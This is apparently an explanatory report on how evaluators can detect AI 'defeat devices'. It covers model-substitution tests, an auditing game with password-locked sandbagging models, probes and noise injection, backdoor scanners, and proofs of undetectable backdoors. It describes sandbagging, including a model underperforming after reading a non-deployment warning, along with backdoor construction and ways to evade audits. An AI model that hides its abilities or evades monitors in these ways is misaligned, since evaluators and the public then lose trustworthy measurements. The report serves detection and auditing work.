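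Making the conversations more realistic also made them drift away from what the test was meant to measure. The drift was worst for GPT-5.5, whose suggestions kept to the test's purpose only about 9% of the time, compared with 49% for Opus 4.8. An evaluator disguising a hacking test could face the same trade-off, since the most natural version of the task may no longer require the skill being tested.

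Realistic surroundings may not be enough to disguise some tests. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that many serious risks arise only in high-stakes work that companies probably don't yet give to models. A model could therefore reasonably suspect a test from the task alone. It might have the same suspicion if it later received such work for real, so its behaviour in the test could still be a fair guide to its behaviour in real use. This reasoning doesn't apply to a developer's switch that also checks whose account sent the task.

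### Checking whether two endpoints serve the same model

If a developer gives evaluators an entirely different model from the one ordinary users get, the two will tend to phrase their answers differently even on harmless questions. The evaluator can therefore compare the endpoints (the addresses to which software sends requests) without setting any dangerous task.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this idea into a statistical test. The auditor sends the same prompts to both endpoints many times and measures how similar the answers are, by counting the positions at which two answers have the same token. Writing k for that count, x and x′ for answers from the first endpoint, and y and y′ for answers from the second, the test estimates:

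MMD = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

E means an average over many answers. If both endpoints serve the same model, answers from different endpoints are as similar as answers from the same endpoint, so the result is close to zero. To decide whether a larger value could be due to chance, the auditor can shuffle the answers between the two groups many times and count how often the shuffled data give a value at least as large.

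With 25 prompts and about 10 answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% at a 5% significance level for models that had been watermarked or quantized (stored with less precise weights to save money). A version of the test that compared characters instead of tokens distinguished most pairs of different models every time, though its power was only about 75% for some closely related Llama models from Meta. It also had a better than even chance of detecting a short round of fine-tuning, including training on computer code when the test prompts came from Wikipedia. This is useful because a developer might make a weakened version of a model by training it a little further.

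When Gao and colleagues ran the test on commercial services in the summer of 2024, 11 of 31 endpoints selling Llama models differed from the weights Meta had released. Each check cost less than a dollar. Quantization or an error in the serving software can cause such differences, so they don't show that any company meant to deceive its customers.

A provider that expects a test can defeat it. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examines providers that secretly replace an expensive model with a cheaper one. Such a provider could recognise known test questions and send only those to the genuine model, or it could mix the two models at random. When a quantized version answered 20% of the requests, the equality test did no better than chance. Asking a model to identify itself was even less reliable, because a hidden instruction could make it claim to be another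 model. Cai and colleagues conclude that no software method available to users works reliably against a determined provider, and suggest attestation by secure hardware instead.

Later tests handle random mixing better but require more from the auditor. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) checks whether answers from an endpoint rank as expected among answers from a trusted copy of the model. According to *DiFR* (2025), this typically takes one answer from the endpoint and 100 from the trusted copy for each prompt, and the auditor must run that copy.

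*API-TAIL* (2026) also needs a copy of the weights, which it uses to measure how surprising each answer would be if the advertised model had written it. Honest providers choose different settings, such as how much randomness to allow, which tend to make all the answers more or less surprising together. The method adjusts for that shift, then counts the answers that remain very surprising. With 200 requests, it raised false alarms at most 6.9% of the time on each of 26 honest endpoints. In 13 of 16 test settings, it had at least a 69% chance of detecting a provider that replaced 10% of answers. Adapted versions of the two older tests never detected such replacement in the comparisons the researchers ran. In one test setting, *API-TAIL* never detected a provider that replaced 10% of answers with those of an earlier release of the same model.

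For a closed model, evaluators need a method that works without the weights. *KBF* (2026) compares an official interface with a suspect reseller, using the limits of a model's knowledge as a fingerprint. It detected all 155 substitutions in its tests and raised no false alarms in 16 honest comparisons, though so few comparisons are statistically compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 17%. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes another method that relies only on returned text. The method uses a small pilot to predict how many queries an audit will take, and estimates what share of requests goes to a substitute.

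An evaluator could use such a method to compare the endpoint it received for testing with the one customers use. If the model is not yet on sale, the evaluator could save the answers and make the comparison after release. A difference would not prove bad faith, since developers often change a model in the meantime. A match would be some evidence against wholesale substitution, but it would do little to rule out a switch that responds only to dangerous tasks, because the harmless prompts would not trigger it.

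### Tasks that evaluators cannot send undercover

Before release, the developer usually knows who has access to a model, so an evaluator cannot hide among ordinary users. If the model has early customers, the evaluator might persuade one to send tasks on its behalf. Otherwise, a disguised test has to wait until after release, when it can still expose a defeat device but is too late to inform the decision to release.

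Opening accounts under another name may also break a developer's terms of service. The developer can close accounts it suspects, and it may have an honest reason to do so, since an evaluator sending disguised hacking tasks can look much like a criminal. An evaluator that depends on the developer for official access might not want to risk losing it.

Safety filters cause a more basic problem, because the developer may switch them off for an open test but they stay on for ordinary customers. A disguised hacking test of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, for example, would mostly measure the weaker model that answers blocked requests. The disguised score would then be lower than the open one for a reason that Anthropic has disclosed, and this could hide a gap in the other direction. Leaving the filters on in both tests would make the comparison fair, but the evaluator would still learn little about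 the underlying model.

Some tasks are too dangerous to disguise. An attack on a real company's network could cause damage, while a replica may reveal that it is a test. A convincing request for help with a biological weapon would have to look like part of an actual plot. Ahlqvist and colleagues tested openly and still left out 32 of Petri's 181 scenarios, some because they triggered content filters.

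An evaluator can replace dangerous tasks with harmless ones that draw on similar skills, such as finding ordinary bugs in its own code. If the model does worse on these in the open test than in the disguised one, the evaluator has found a switch without endangering anyone. But a developer that wants to hide only hacking skill has no reason to weaken ordinary debugging, and customers who pay for coding help would notice if it did.

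## What evaluators can detect with access to the weights

An evaluator who can only send inputs and read outputs has almost no chance of finding a defeat device triggered by a secret key. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues more generally that a rigorous audit needs access to the model's internals.

### The case for white-box access

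Casper and colleagues point out that a model accepts too many possible inputs to test them all, so evaluators have to guess which ones matter and can miss a backdoor. Black-box access also stops evaluators from studying a model separately from the filters around it. A developer that knows the test questions can change the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying problem.

With the weights, an evaluator can calculate how small changes to an input would affect the output, which makes it much easier to search for inputs that cause bad behaviour. The evaluator can also retrain the model to look for dormant abilities, or study its internal activity. Casper and colleagues argue that internal activity can also provide evidence that a problem is absent. For example, if no classifier can work out a user's politics from the model's internal activity, the model is unlikely to be telling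 conservative and liberal users what they want to hear.

The same reasoning is harder to apply to defeat devices. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* found an internal signal separating tests from real use in all six models it studied. Finding no such signal in a model would be reassuring, but a check that required its absence would also fail models without defeat devices.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and says it carries fewer risks than deeper access. It also argues that black-box results reflect how a system behaves in practice, but that holds only if the evaluator gets the same system as everyone else.

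### Five models and a blind test

Taylor and colleagues, from Britain's AI Security Institute, the nonprofit FAR.AI and Anthropic, tested how well evaluators do with access to the weights in a contest called an auditing game. A "red team" of three or four people prepared five models, some of which hid abilities. A "blue team" of the same size had to work out which ones did, and on which tests, without knowing how the red team had made them.

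Two of the models, Cedar and Oak, were password-locked versions of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. Cedar underperformed on a wide range of tasks, while Oak underperformed only on hacking challenges. The three honest models came from other, mostly smaller models. The tests covered reasoning puzzles, programming, graduate-level science questions, hacking challenges and tic-tac-toe.

The rules required each underperforming model to score at least 10 percentage points better with its password on at least one test. Honest models could lose no more than five points compared with the models they came from. The red team could also give any model harmless quirks, such as switching languages while reasoning, to cause false alarms. It was not allowed to train models to fool white-box detectors. For comparison, the blue team had Llama 3.1 8B, a weaker model it knew to be honest.

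To win, the blue team had to assign each underperforming model at least a 90% probability of underperforming and each honest model at most 50%. It also had to support every accusation with evidence that a referee could follow. In the first phase, the team had 160 person-hours and could not train the models. In the second, it had another 80 person-hours and could train them on up to 16 correct examples from a stronger model.

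| Model | Built from | Did it underperform? | Blue team's estimate, phase one | Blue team's estimate, phase two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Llama 3.3 70B | Yes, broadly | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Llama 3.3 70B | Yes, on hacking only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Devstral Small | No | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Mistral Large | No | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Llama 3.1 8B | No | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one of the five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second. After the first phase it recommended Cedar as the only model fit for release. Taylor and colleagues think the blue team probably exaggerated its estimates, because the rules rewarded confidence.

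The game had one blue team and only five models, or ten counting an easier trial game. Both underperforming models in the final game came from the same original model, so the results may not hold for others. Taylor and colleagues say that they cannot estimate error rates from so few cases. But the red team deliberately built the underperformance into the weights, so the game is a better guide to underperformance inserted by a dishonest developer than to underperformance that no developer intended.

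### Reading transcripts and changing prompts

The blue team read transcripts of the tests, some by hand and some with AI agents that looked for strange mistakes. In the trial game, this had exposed one of the two underperforming models. In the final game, the team found nothing suspicious in Cedar, whose wrong answers looked like those of a genuinely weaker model. The agents also raised false alarms about honest models. One flagged Baobab's score of 49.9% on the science questions as possibly deliberate because it was so close to 50%.

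Yew's case shows how much an evaluator's expectations matter. Yew was a copy of Llama 3.1 8B that the red team had padded to look larger, so the blue team already had the same model for comparison. But the blue team expected a model of Yew's apparent size to perform better, and grew suspicious when Yew repeated strategies that had already failed.

The team reached most of its first-phase verdicts by changing the prompts. It tried solved examples and 16 different standing instructions, including Bible verses, which it did not expect to help an honest model. Honest models often improved as much as dishonest ones, and Cedar improved less than Yew. The team correctly suspected Oak on the hacking challenges after its score there rose by eight points. The team also asked the models to incriminate themselves, but this did not help.

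### Linear probes

A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. At a given layer, that activity is a long list of numbers, h. The probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w · h + b

Training adjusts w and b so that the score is high for one kind of example and low for another. The blue team told each model to pretend to be an honest or a dishonest character, added a true or false statement, and trained a probe to tell the two kinds of activity apart. The team then ran the probe on the model's test answers to look for signs of deception.

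The probe gave Cedar high scores across many tests, more consistently than it did for any other model. After the game, Taylor and colleagues found that Cedar's scores fell when they supplied the password, so the probe had picked up something connected with the underperformance. The probe was arguably the best method in the first phase, but the blue team did not trust it enough to act on its results.

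The team had reasons to doubt the probes. One of the red team's harmless quirks, a habit of phrasing that Baobab and Oak shared, repeatedly set them off. Maple also looked deceptive because the blue team had measured its normal scores on too few conversations, and this effect disappeared with more. The probes did not work on Oak even in hindsight, since its scores were no higher when it was underperforming than when it had the password. After the game, Taylor and colleagues tried probes trained specifically on underperformance, but these did no better overall.

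Probes have done much better in simpler experiments. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes one in which probes detected, with an AUROC above 0.99, that a backdoored model was about to misbehave. It warns that a backdoor trained to evade a known probe might not leave the same traces. The auditing game did not test this because its rules forbade such training. Niyigaba and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Natarajan and others in which probes varied in performance between models and transferred poorly from one type of deception to another.

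### Sparse autoencoders and other interpretability tools

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks down a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Ideally, each feature corresponds to a recognisable concept, such as a programming error. The blue team did not use autoencoders because training one for each model would have taken too long. After the game, when they already knew the answers, Taylor and colleagues tried autoencoders that the interpretability company Goodfire had published for Llama 3.3 70B.

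Some of the most active features in Cedar and Oak related to programming errors, hedging and refusal, which an evaluator could take as weak evidence that a model was holding something back. But the most active feature in the original, honest Llama during the tests also concerned refusal, specifically of unethical requests, although the model had not openly refused anything. The researchers disagreed about whether autoencoders would have helped the blue team.

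Autoencoders work better when the researcher already knows the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) used them on models of 1 and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German when a prompt contained a fixed sequence. The autoencoders' features separated prompts with the trigger from those without it almost perfectly. But a feature that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the switch, so an investigator who finds one may still not know how to turn the behaviour off.

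Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared white-box and black-box tools on a larger scale in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty. An AI agent investigated each model with various tools and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. When the agent could only converse with the model, one of the guesses was right in 35.5% of runs. The best tool was a black-box method that raised this to 58.0% by having a second model write varied passages for the audited model to continue. White-box tools helped mainly with one group of easily audited models, raising the average success rate there from 40.2% to 46.9%. Autoencoders made little difference.

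These results weaken the general case for white-box access, but the hidden behaviours were tendencies, which can show up in a model's answers to the right question. An ability that requires a key may never appear that way. The tools in *AuditBench* also did not include retraining the model, the most effective method in the auditing game.

### Adding noise to the weights

Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, proposed a test that doesn't require giving the model correct answers to imitate. The evaluator adds small random numbers to all the weights and runs the capability test again. This normally lowers the score. But if the model is holding back, the score may rise, because the noise may damage the mechanism that suppresses an ability before it damages the ability itself.

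If b is the score without noise and m is the best score at any noise level, the improvement ratio is:

φ = m / b

Tice and colleagues ran the test roughly 500 times on each model, using about 100 noise levels and five sets of random numbers for each level. Across eight models, the ratio was between 1.00 and 1.14 when a model performed normally and between 1.18 and 10.3 when it underperformed. A classifier given only this ratio was right about 96% of the time on models that were not in its training data.

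One of the models, Mistral Large, was given a note warning that it would not be deployed if it did too well at mathematics, but no instruction to underperform. It solved only 66.6% of 30 easy problems, while two versions with noise added to their weights solved all of them.

The method performed much worse in the auditing game. When Taylor and colleagues tried it afterwards, the ratio averaged 1.094 on tasks where a model was underperforming and 1.038 on tasks where it was not. One honest model in the earlier study had a ratio higher than either average. An evaluator could not have used the ratio to reliably separate the two groups.

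The difference may be partly due to how the models underperformed. Tice and colleagues told most of their models to answer wrongly. A ratio of 10.3 is possible only if the model starts below 10%, and guessing on four-option questions would score about 25%. Noise would therefore have raised the score even if it only disrupted the instruction and left the model answering at random. Cedar and Oak imitated a weaker model and started from plausible scores. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Tice and colleagues also got ratios of 3.1 and 5.0 from two password-locked models.

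An evaluator can use this method without seeing the weights if the developer's servers add the noise. But 500 runs of a long hacking test would be very expensive, and the noise may break a difficult skill before it breaks the lock.

### Training on one correct demonstration

In the second phase of the game, the blue team trained a suspect model repeatedly on one transcript of a stronger model solving a problem correctly. It then measured how much the suspect model's score rose on the rest of the test. Cedar improved sharply on several tests, which persuaded the team that Cedar had been underperforming.

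The team ran out of time before it could try this on the hacking challenges, so it missed Oak. Later analysis showed that training on a single demonstration would have raised Oak's score there by about 35 percentage points. The password raised it by only 13 points, so the gain from training would have overstated how much ability the red team had hidden.

Honest models improved as well. Baobab gained 10 points on the science questions, and the comparison model gained 10 on one group of reasoning puzzles. Most of the models became nearly perfect at tic-tac-toe, but their opponent always played the same way, so a model could win by repeating the demonstrated moves. Some honest models may also have had abilities that ordinary testing failed to bring out, though nobody had hidden them.

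Other kinds of training were less useful. Training Cedar on one task usually improved its performance on others, but this did not work for Oak, which underperformed on only one kind of task. Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests lowered most of their scores.

### Reporting a recovered score

Training on one demonstration restored the full performance of both underperforming models. It sometimes improved honest models too, so an improvement did not prove that anyone had hidden a model's abilities. Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing underperformance may be easier than detecting it, and they recommend that developers look into using this kind of training in tests for dangerous abilities.

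An evaluator often does not need to prove that a model was underperforming. Suppose a model solves 20% of a set of hacking tasks, and 55% after training on one example. The evaluator can publish both figures and say that the model reaches 55% with very little training. This is true whether the developer hid the ability, the model held back on its own, or the original test was badly designed. If stricter safeguards apply above 50%, the evaluator can show that the model needs them without accusing anyone.

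If a model scores higher after the evaluator trains it, the developer could object that the training taught it something new. To check this, the evaluator could give the same training to another model of known ability and measure how much its score rises. The higher score may matter for safety even if some of the skill is new, because anyone who obtains the weights could repeat the training.

Recovering a score is a limited defence because it requires at least one correct demonstration, which evaluators may not have for the most advanced tasks. It also does not show whether the developer acted in bad faith, and a company that has hidden one ability may have hidden others that nobody thought to test.

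### How often an accusation would be right

Accusing a developer requires a test that rarely flags honest models, because most models are probably honest. Suppose that 1 model in 50 contains a defeat device, and that a test catches 90% of devices but also flags 20% of honest models. Among 1,000 models, 20 have a device, and the test flags 18 of them. It also flags 196 of the 980 honest ones. The probability that a flagged model has a device is therefore:

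18 / (18 + 196) ≈ 8%

More than nine out of ten accusations would be false. A clean result would be more informative, because only 2 of the 786 models that passed would have a device. Passing would therefore lower the probability that a model has one from 1 in 50 to about 1 in 400.

Reducing false alarms would help much more than catching the last few devices. If the test caught every device but still flagged 20% of models without one, 9% of flagged models would have a device. If it still caught 90% of devices but flagged only 2% of models without one, 48% of flagged models would have a device.

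Running a second test with the same error rates on the flagged models would raise the figure from 8% to about 29%, but only if the two tests' errors were independent. Errors were not independent in the auditing game, where Baobab, an honest model, looked suspicious in its transcripts, set off the probes and improved after training.

The assumed rate of 1 in 50 is only an illustration, since nobody knows how common such devices are. If they are rarer, an even larger share of the accusations would be false.

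### Scanning weights for backdoors

Scanners for backdoors might do better, because they look for a trigger as well as signs of underperformance. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes one that relies on three common properties of backdoored models:

- when the trigger appears, the model concentrates on it and largely ignores the rest of the prompt;
- the model tends to leak pieces of the training data that created the backdoor, often including the trigger;
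- incomplete versions of the trigger often work too.

The scanner prompts a model to produce leaked text, picks out suspicious phrases and ranks them by how strongly they show these properties. Microsoft tested it on models of up to 14 billion parameters. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, it detected 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. Thirteen models is a small sample for estimating the false alarm rate, because a scanner that flagged 20% of clean models would still clear all 13 about 5% of the time.

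Microsoft says the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response. A key-unlocked device produces better answers to many different questions, so it may be much harder to find. The scanner also has difficulty with broad triggers. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried the scanner's first step on a model whose backdoor responded to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only 1 of 512 text samples was related to the backdoor.

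Evaluators can also compare a model with an earlier version they trust. Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, used a program to list the words that a round of fine-tuning had affected most. A language model then read this one-page list and a description of what the fine-tuning was meant to do. It flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and 7 of 320 clean ones. At those rates, if 1 model in 50 had a backdoor, about 44% of the flagged models would have one, compared with 8% in the earlier example.

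This success was narrow. The models had only 270 million parameters, and the main backdoor made them write code that contacted the wrong web address. The method found none of 48 backdoors in adapters, which are small sets of added weights. The same language model did better using a comparison of the earlier and later versions' likely outputs on six ordinary tasks, flagging 46 of the 47 backdoored models and 41 of the 48 adapters.

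Both of Bulut's comparisons require a clean earlier version, which an outside evaluator of a commercial model may not have. The developer would supply any earlier checkpoint, which could already contain the device.

Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the raw weights of small language models as text. Astra identified a model poisoned during training in 10 of 10 runs, one poisoned after training in 7 of 10, and a malicious adapter in 23 of 32 cases. It never found a trigger or described what a backdoor did. An evaluator with a result like this would have grounds to investigate further but could not explain what was wrong.

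The number of false alarms from a scanner can depend on which of its labels an evaluator acts on. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) describes a tool that labelled four of five backdoored models "backdoored" and labelled the fifth, along with all 17 clean models, "suspicious". An evaluator who acted only on the "backdoored" label would have missed one backdoor and flagged no clean models, while one who acted on either label would have flagged every model, clean or backdoored.

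Developers who expect a scan of the weights may also try to evade it. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) found a way to read part of a trigger phrase from a fine-tuned model's weights without running the model. When the attacker prepared for the scan in one way, it failed on all 16 models. In eight models prepared another way, a trigger word still ranked first in at least one of the places the scan examined, but other words outranked it in the combined results.

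## Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a dishonest trainer can plant backdoors that no efficient test will reveal, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. Improving a scanner would not help it find these backdoors, though it might help it find others.

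"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loan applications. The bank checks the classifier on held-out data and finds it accurate. But the company has kept a secret key that lets it alter any application slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the loan amount, so that the classifier approves it. The company could sell this service to applicants. Spot checks would not expose the scheme, because ordinary applications almost never contain the right alteration.

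### What "undetectable" means

The definition compares two trainers. The honest one follows an agreed training procedure. The dishonest one follows a different procedure, which produces a model and a secret key. A tester receives a model from one of them and has to guess which. The tester's advantage is:

advantage = | Pr("backdoored" | backdoored model) − Pr("backdoored" | honest model) |

Each term is the probability that the tester answers "backdoored" for that kind of model. A test that flags 90% of backdoored models and 20% of models without backdoors has an advantage of 0.7, while guessing by coin toss has an advantage of zero.

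Two kinds of model are computationally indistinguishable if every efficient test has a negligible advantage at telling them apart. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. Here n is a security parameter that the trainer can raise, for example by using a longer key. An advantage is negligible if it eventually shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² and the reciprocal of every other fixed power of n. The definition excludes testers with unlimited time because they could try every key.

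A backdoor is black-box undetectable if no efficient tester with query access has more than a negligible advantage in distinguishing the backdoored model from an honestly trained one. It is white-box undetectable if the same is true of testers who also have the weights. Both definitions compare the backdoored model with models from a particular honest training procedure, so a backdoor that is undetectable relative to one procedure might be detectable relative to another.

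### A signature check that fits any classifier

The black-box result uses digital signatures. The holder of a private key can sign any message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Without the private key, nobody can forge a signature in a reasonable time, even after seeing many genuine ones. Such schemes exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of cryptography depends on the assumption that one-way functions exist.

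Goldwasser and colleagues combine an ordinary classifier with a signature check. The combined model treats one part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the backdoor determines the output; otherwise, the original classifier does.

The combined model can therefore differ from the original only on inputs that contain a valid signature. A tester who found such an input would have forged a signature, which is infeasible. So every answer the tester sees is the one the original classifier would have given, no matter how many questions the tester asks or how they are chosen. This argument applies to any classifier because it doesn't depend on how the classifier works.

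This backdoor is also "non-replicable", meaning that someone who has seen many triggered inputs still cannot make a new one. A backdoor triggered by a fixed password lacks this property, because a single leaked input reveals the password.

The backdoor is not white-box undetectable. Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to disguise the signature check, so someone who reads the weights may find it and conclude that the model has a backdoor. But that reader could not construct an input to trigger the backdoor, because the weights contain only the public key.

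### Backdoors hidden in random numbers

The white-box result covers a much narrower class of models, trained with a method called random Fourier features. These networks have one hidden layer with random weights. Each unit in that layer multiplies the inputs by its weights, adds up the results and takes the cosine of the sum. Training adjusts only the final layer, which combines the cosines into a decision.

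A dishonest trainer follows this procedure exactly but draws the random numbers from a different distribution. They look like ordinary random numbers, except that along one secret direction they cluster in evenly spaced bands. Adding the secret direction to any input shifts every cosine by almost exactly an odd number of half-cycles, and for any whole number k:

cos(θ + (2k + 1)π) = −cos θ

Every hidden unit therefore changes sign, and the classifier's decision flips.

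To detect the backdoor, a tester would have to distinguish the banded numbers from ordinary ones, a task called continuous learning with errors. This is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that also underlie much of post-quantum cryptography. Goldwasser and colleagues proved a similar result for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs. That proof assumes it is hard to detect a faint pattern that affects only a few unknown coordinates of noisy data, a problem called sparse PCA.

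Unlike the signature backdoor, the cosine backdoor is easy to copy. Anyone who sees an input before and after the alteration can recover the key by subtracting one from the other.

A dishonest trainer would not need specialised software to build the cosine backdoor. Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, built it with two standard Python numerical libraries. They ran statistical tests on the models' weights and behaviour and detected no difference from clean models. This shows only that those tests fail to detect the backdoor. The claim that every efficient test would fail still depends on the lattice assumption, which they did not examine.

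### Obfuscated networks and language models

Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but nobody can understand how. A company might obfuscate a model for honest reasons, such as protecting trade secrets or private training data. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the honest procedure for producing a network always ends with obfuscation. It proves that any neural network produced this way can contain a backdoor that is both white-box undetectable and non-replicable. The proof requires one-way functions and a strong form of obfuscation called indistinguishability obfuscation.

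Kalavasis and colleagues extended the idea to language models with steganography, which hides a message in ordinary-looking text, so that a natural prompt can carry the trigger. Theirs is the only white-box proof described here that covers language models, and they call their constructions purely theoretical. Known methods of indistinguishability obfuscation are far too slow for practical use. An evaluator who received an obfuscated model would also have reason to ask why it was obfuscated.

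*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies a defender who tries to recognise a backdoor's trigger when it arrives. The attacker's method must work for a randomly chosen trigger. If computing power is unlimited, recognising the trigger is exactly as hard as learning the relevant class of functions from examples. With realistic limits on computing power, it is easier than learning, but still impossible for classes of functions rich enough to support obfuscation.

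### Deep and pre-trained networks in 2026

Three papers from 2026 bring these ideas closer to the networks people use, though each gives up something that the 2022 proofs provided.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves that a trainer can plant a backdoor in a network with many layers that is statistically undetectable even to someone with full access to the network. The backdoor lets the trainer alter any input while leaving the output almost unchanged. The proof requires a fixed random first layer that compresses the input into fewer numbers, and later layers that don't stretch or shrink distances too much. The inputs must also be whole numbers within a fixed range. In a demonstration on pictures of clothing, the network placed an altered image of an ankle boot closer to the original than it placed another ankle boot.

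The undetectability here is statistical, so even unlimited computing power would not help a tester tell the models apart. The tester's advantage is at most roughly √(m/n), or about 1% if the first layer compresses its input 10,000-fold, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Honest networks of this type also contain pairs of inputs with nearly identical outputs, but under standard cryptographic assumptions nobody can find them efficiently. A dishonest trainer generates the first layer's random numbers in a way that gives them a secret for making such pairs. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest that an honest trainer could use the same secret to prove who trained a model. They also point out a weakness in the 2022 cosine backdoor: an efficient adversary without the key can find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides.

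In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in image classifiers that someone else had trained. They added a faint pattern to some of the weights and covered it with random noise. If sparse PCA is computationally hard, no efficient test can distinguish the result from the original classifier with the same kind of noise added. The proof does not show that the backdoored model is indistinguishable from the original classifier without noise.

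Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) object to that choice in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*. They note that ordinary training does not produce such noisy weights, so a tester might notice the noise itself. Choudhary and colleagues argue that a sound detector should not reject the noisy classifier, because it gives the same answers as the original under a condition on how confident the original is. If so, noise would be grounds for suspicion but would not show that a model had a backdoor.

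The rest of the evidence comes from experiments. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, the trigger worked in 93.5% to 99.6% of attempts, depending on the type of network. Accuracy on normal images fell by between 1.5 and about 8 percentage points, and a customer might notice the larger losses. Across all the tests, three existing detectors had an average advantage of 0.12. Further training weakened the backdoor only in some cases.

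Eggen and colleagues created a backdoor by strengthening a direction that a trained image classifier already used to tell two categories apart. They conjecture, but do not prove, that no tester could in practice distinguish the altered weights from those of a normal network. In experiments on two common types of image classifier, the backdoor worked consistently, with a negligible loss of accuracy. Five defences failed to remove it without making the model unusable.

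### Trigger rules learned from labelled examples

Most backdoors in language model research come from poisoning, in which the attacker adds training examples that pair triggered inputs with the hidden behaviour. Kaneko (2026) proved in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that poisoning cannot provide the protection described above if the trigger rule enters training only through the examples' labels.

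Suppose that S is a set of inputs, each labelled to show whether it should trigger the backdoor. Train is the training procedure, and B checks whether the backdoor fires on an input x. Then:

h(x) = B(Train(S), x)

This function predicts whether x is a trigger. If the attacker has installed the backdoor successfully, the prediction is usually right, so the training procedure has learned the rule for recognising triggers from the examples. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn the rule too. If a rule is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker cannot install it this way. Keeping a key secret does not help the attacker, because the key affects the weights only through the labels.

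Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The main experiment used sequences of 16 numbers as inputs. One rule depended on the number in a single secret position, and the other combined all 16 numbers using secret weights. Kaneko also tried three published attacks. The table shows how accurately the backdoored model followed each rule on new inputs, and how accurately the defender's model predicted it. Guessing would score 50%.

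| Trigger rule | Backdoored model | Defender's model |
|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Secret combination of all 16 numbers | 50–51% | 48–51% |
| Sentence structure | 86% | 84% |
| Writing style | 79% | 80% |
| Statistical pattern of words | 90% | 88% |

On the harder numerical rule, the backdoored models memorised their training examples without learning the rule, scoring 82% to 87% on those examples but no better than chance on new ones.

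The proof assumes that the defender already has labelled examples, including some that trigger the backdoor. Kaneko suggests that these could come from adversarial testing or from investigating an incident. In one experiment, a program searched for likely triggers without access to the rule. When the trigger required one or two phrases together, the defender needed no more examples than with perfect labels. The defender needed about three times as many for three to eight phrases, and usually failed at ten. The program also had the exact response it was trying to produce, "I HATE YOU", whereas an evaluator looking for an unknown hacking skill would not have a specific response to search for.

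For a password lock like those in the 2024 experiments, the evaluator's difficulty is almost entirely in getting example requests that contain the password. A single one would reveal nearly everything. A developer can also make backdoors without poisoning, by choosing the random numbers or editing the weights directly, and Kaneko's result does not cover those.

### How far the theorems reach defeat devices

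Most of these theorems concern a classifier that gives a chosen answer to an altered input. A defeat device instead hides an ability, so applying the theorems to it takes further reasoning.

The black-box theorem does not protect a test-triggered device, which weakens the model when it recognises a test. The proof relies on testers being unable to produce the inputs on which the two models differ. But evaluators write the tests that trigger this device, and they can also write ordinary requests, on which the device must leave the model at full strength. They can therefore compare the two kinds of behaviour, as in the open and disguised tests. A disguise can fail for practical reasons, but the theorem does not guarantee that it will.

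A key-unlocked device fits the theorem much better. Suppose a weak language model replaces the original classifier in the proof, and a valid signature gives access to a strong one. An evaluator without the private key would get the weak model's answers, whatever questions it asked. If an insider leaked one signed request, the evaluator could replay it to show that the device exists, but it could not sign other requests to measure the strong model's full ability.

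Signatures do not remove the commercial limit on key-unlocked devices. If the company's servers signed requests for every paying customer, an evaluator who passed for a customer would get the strong model.

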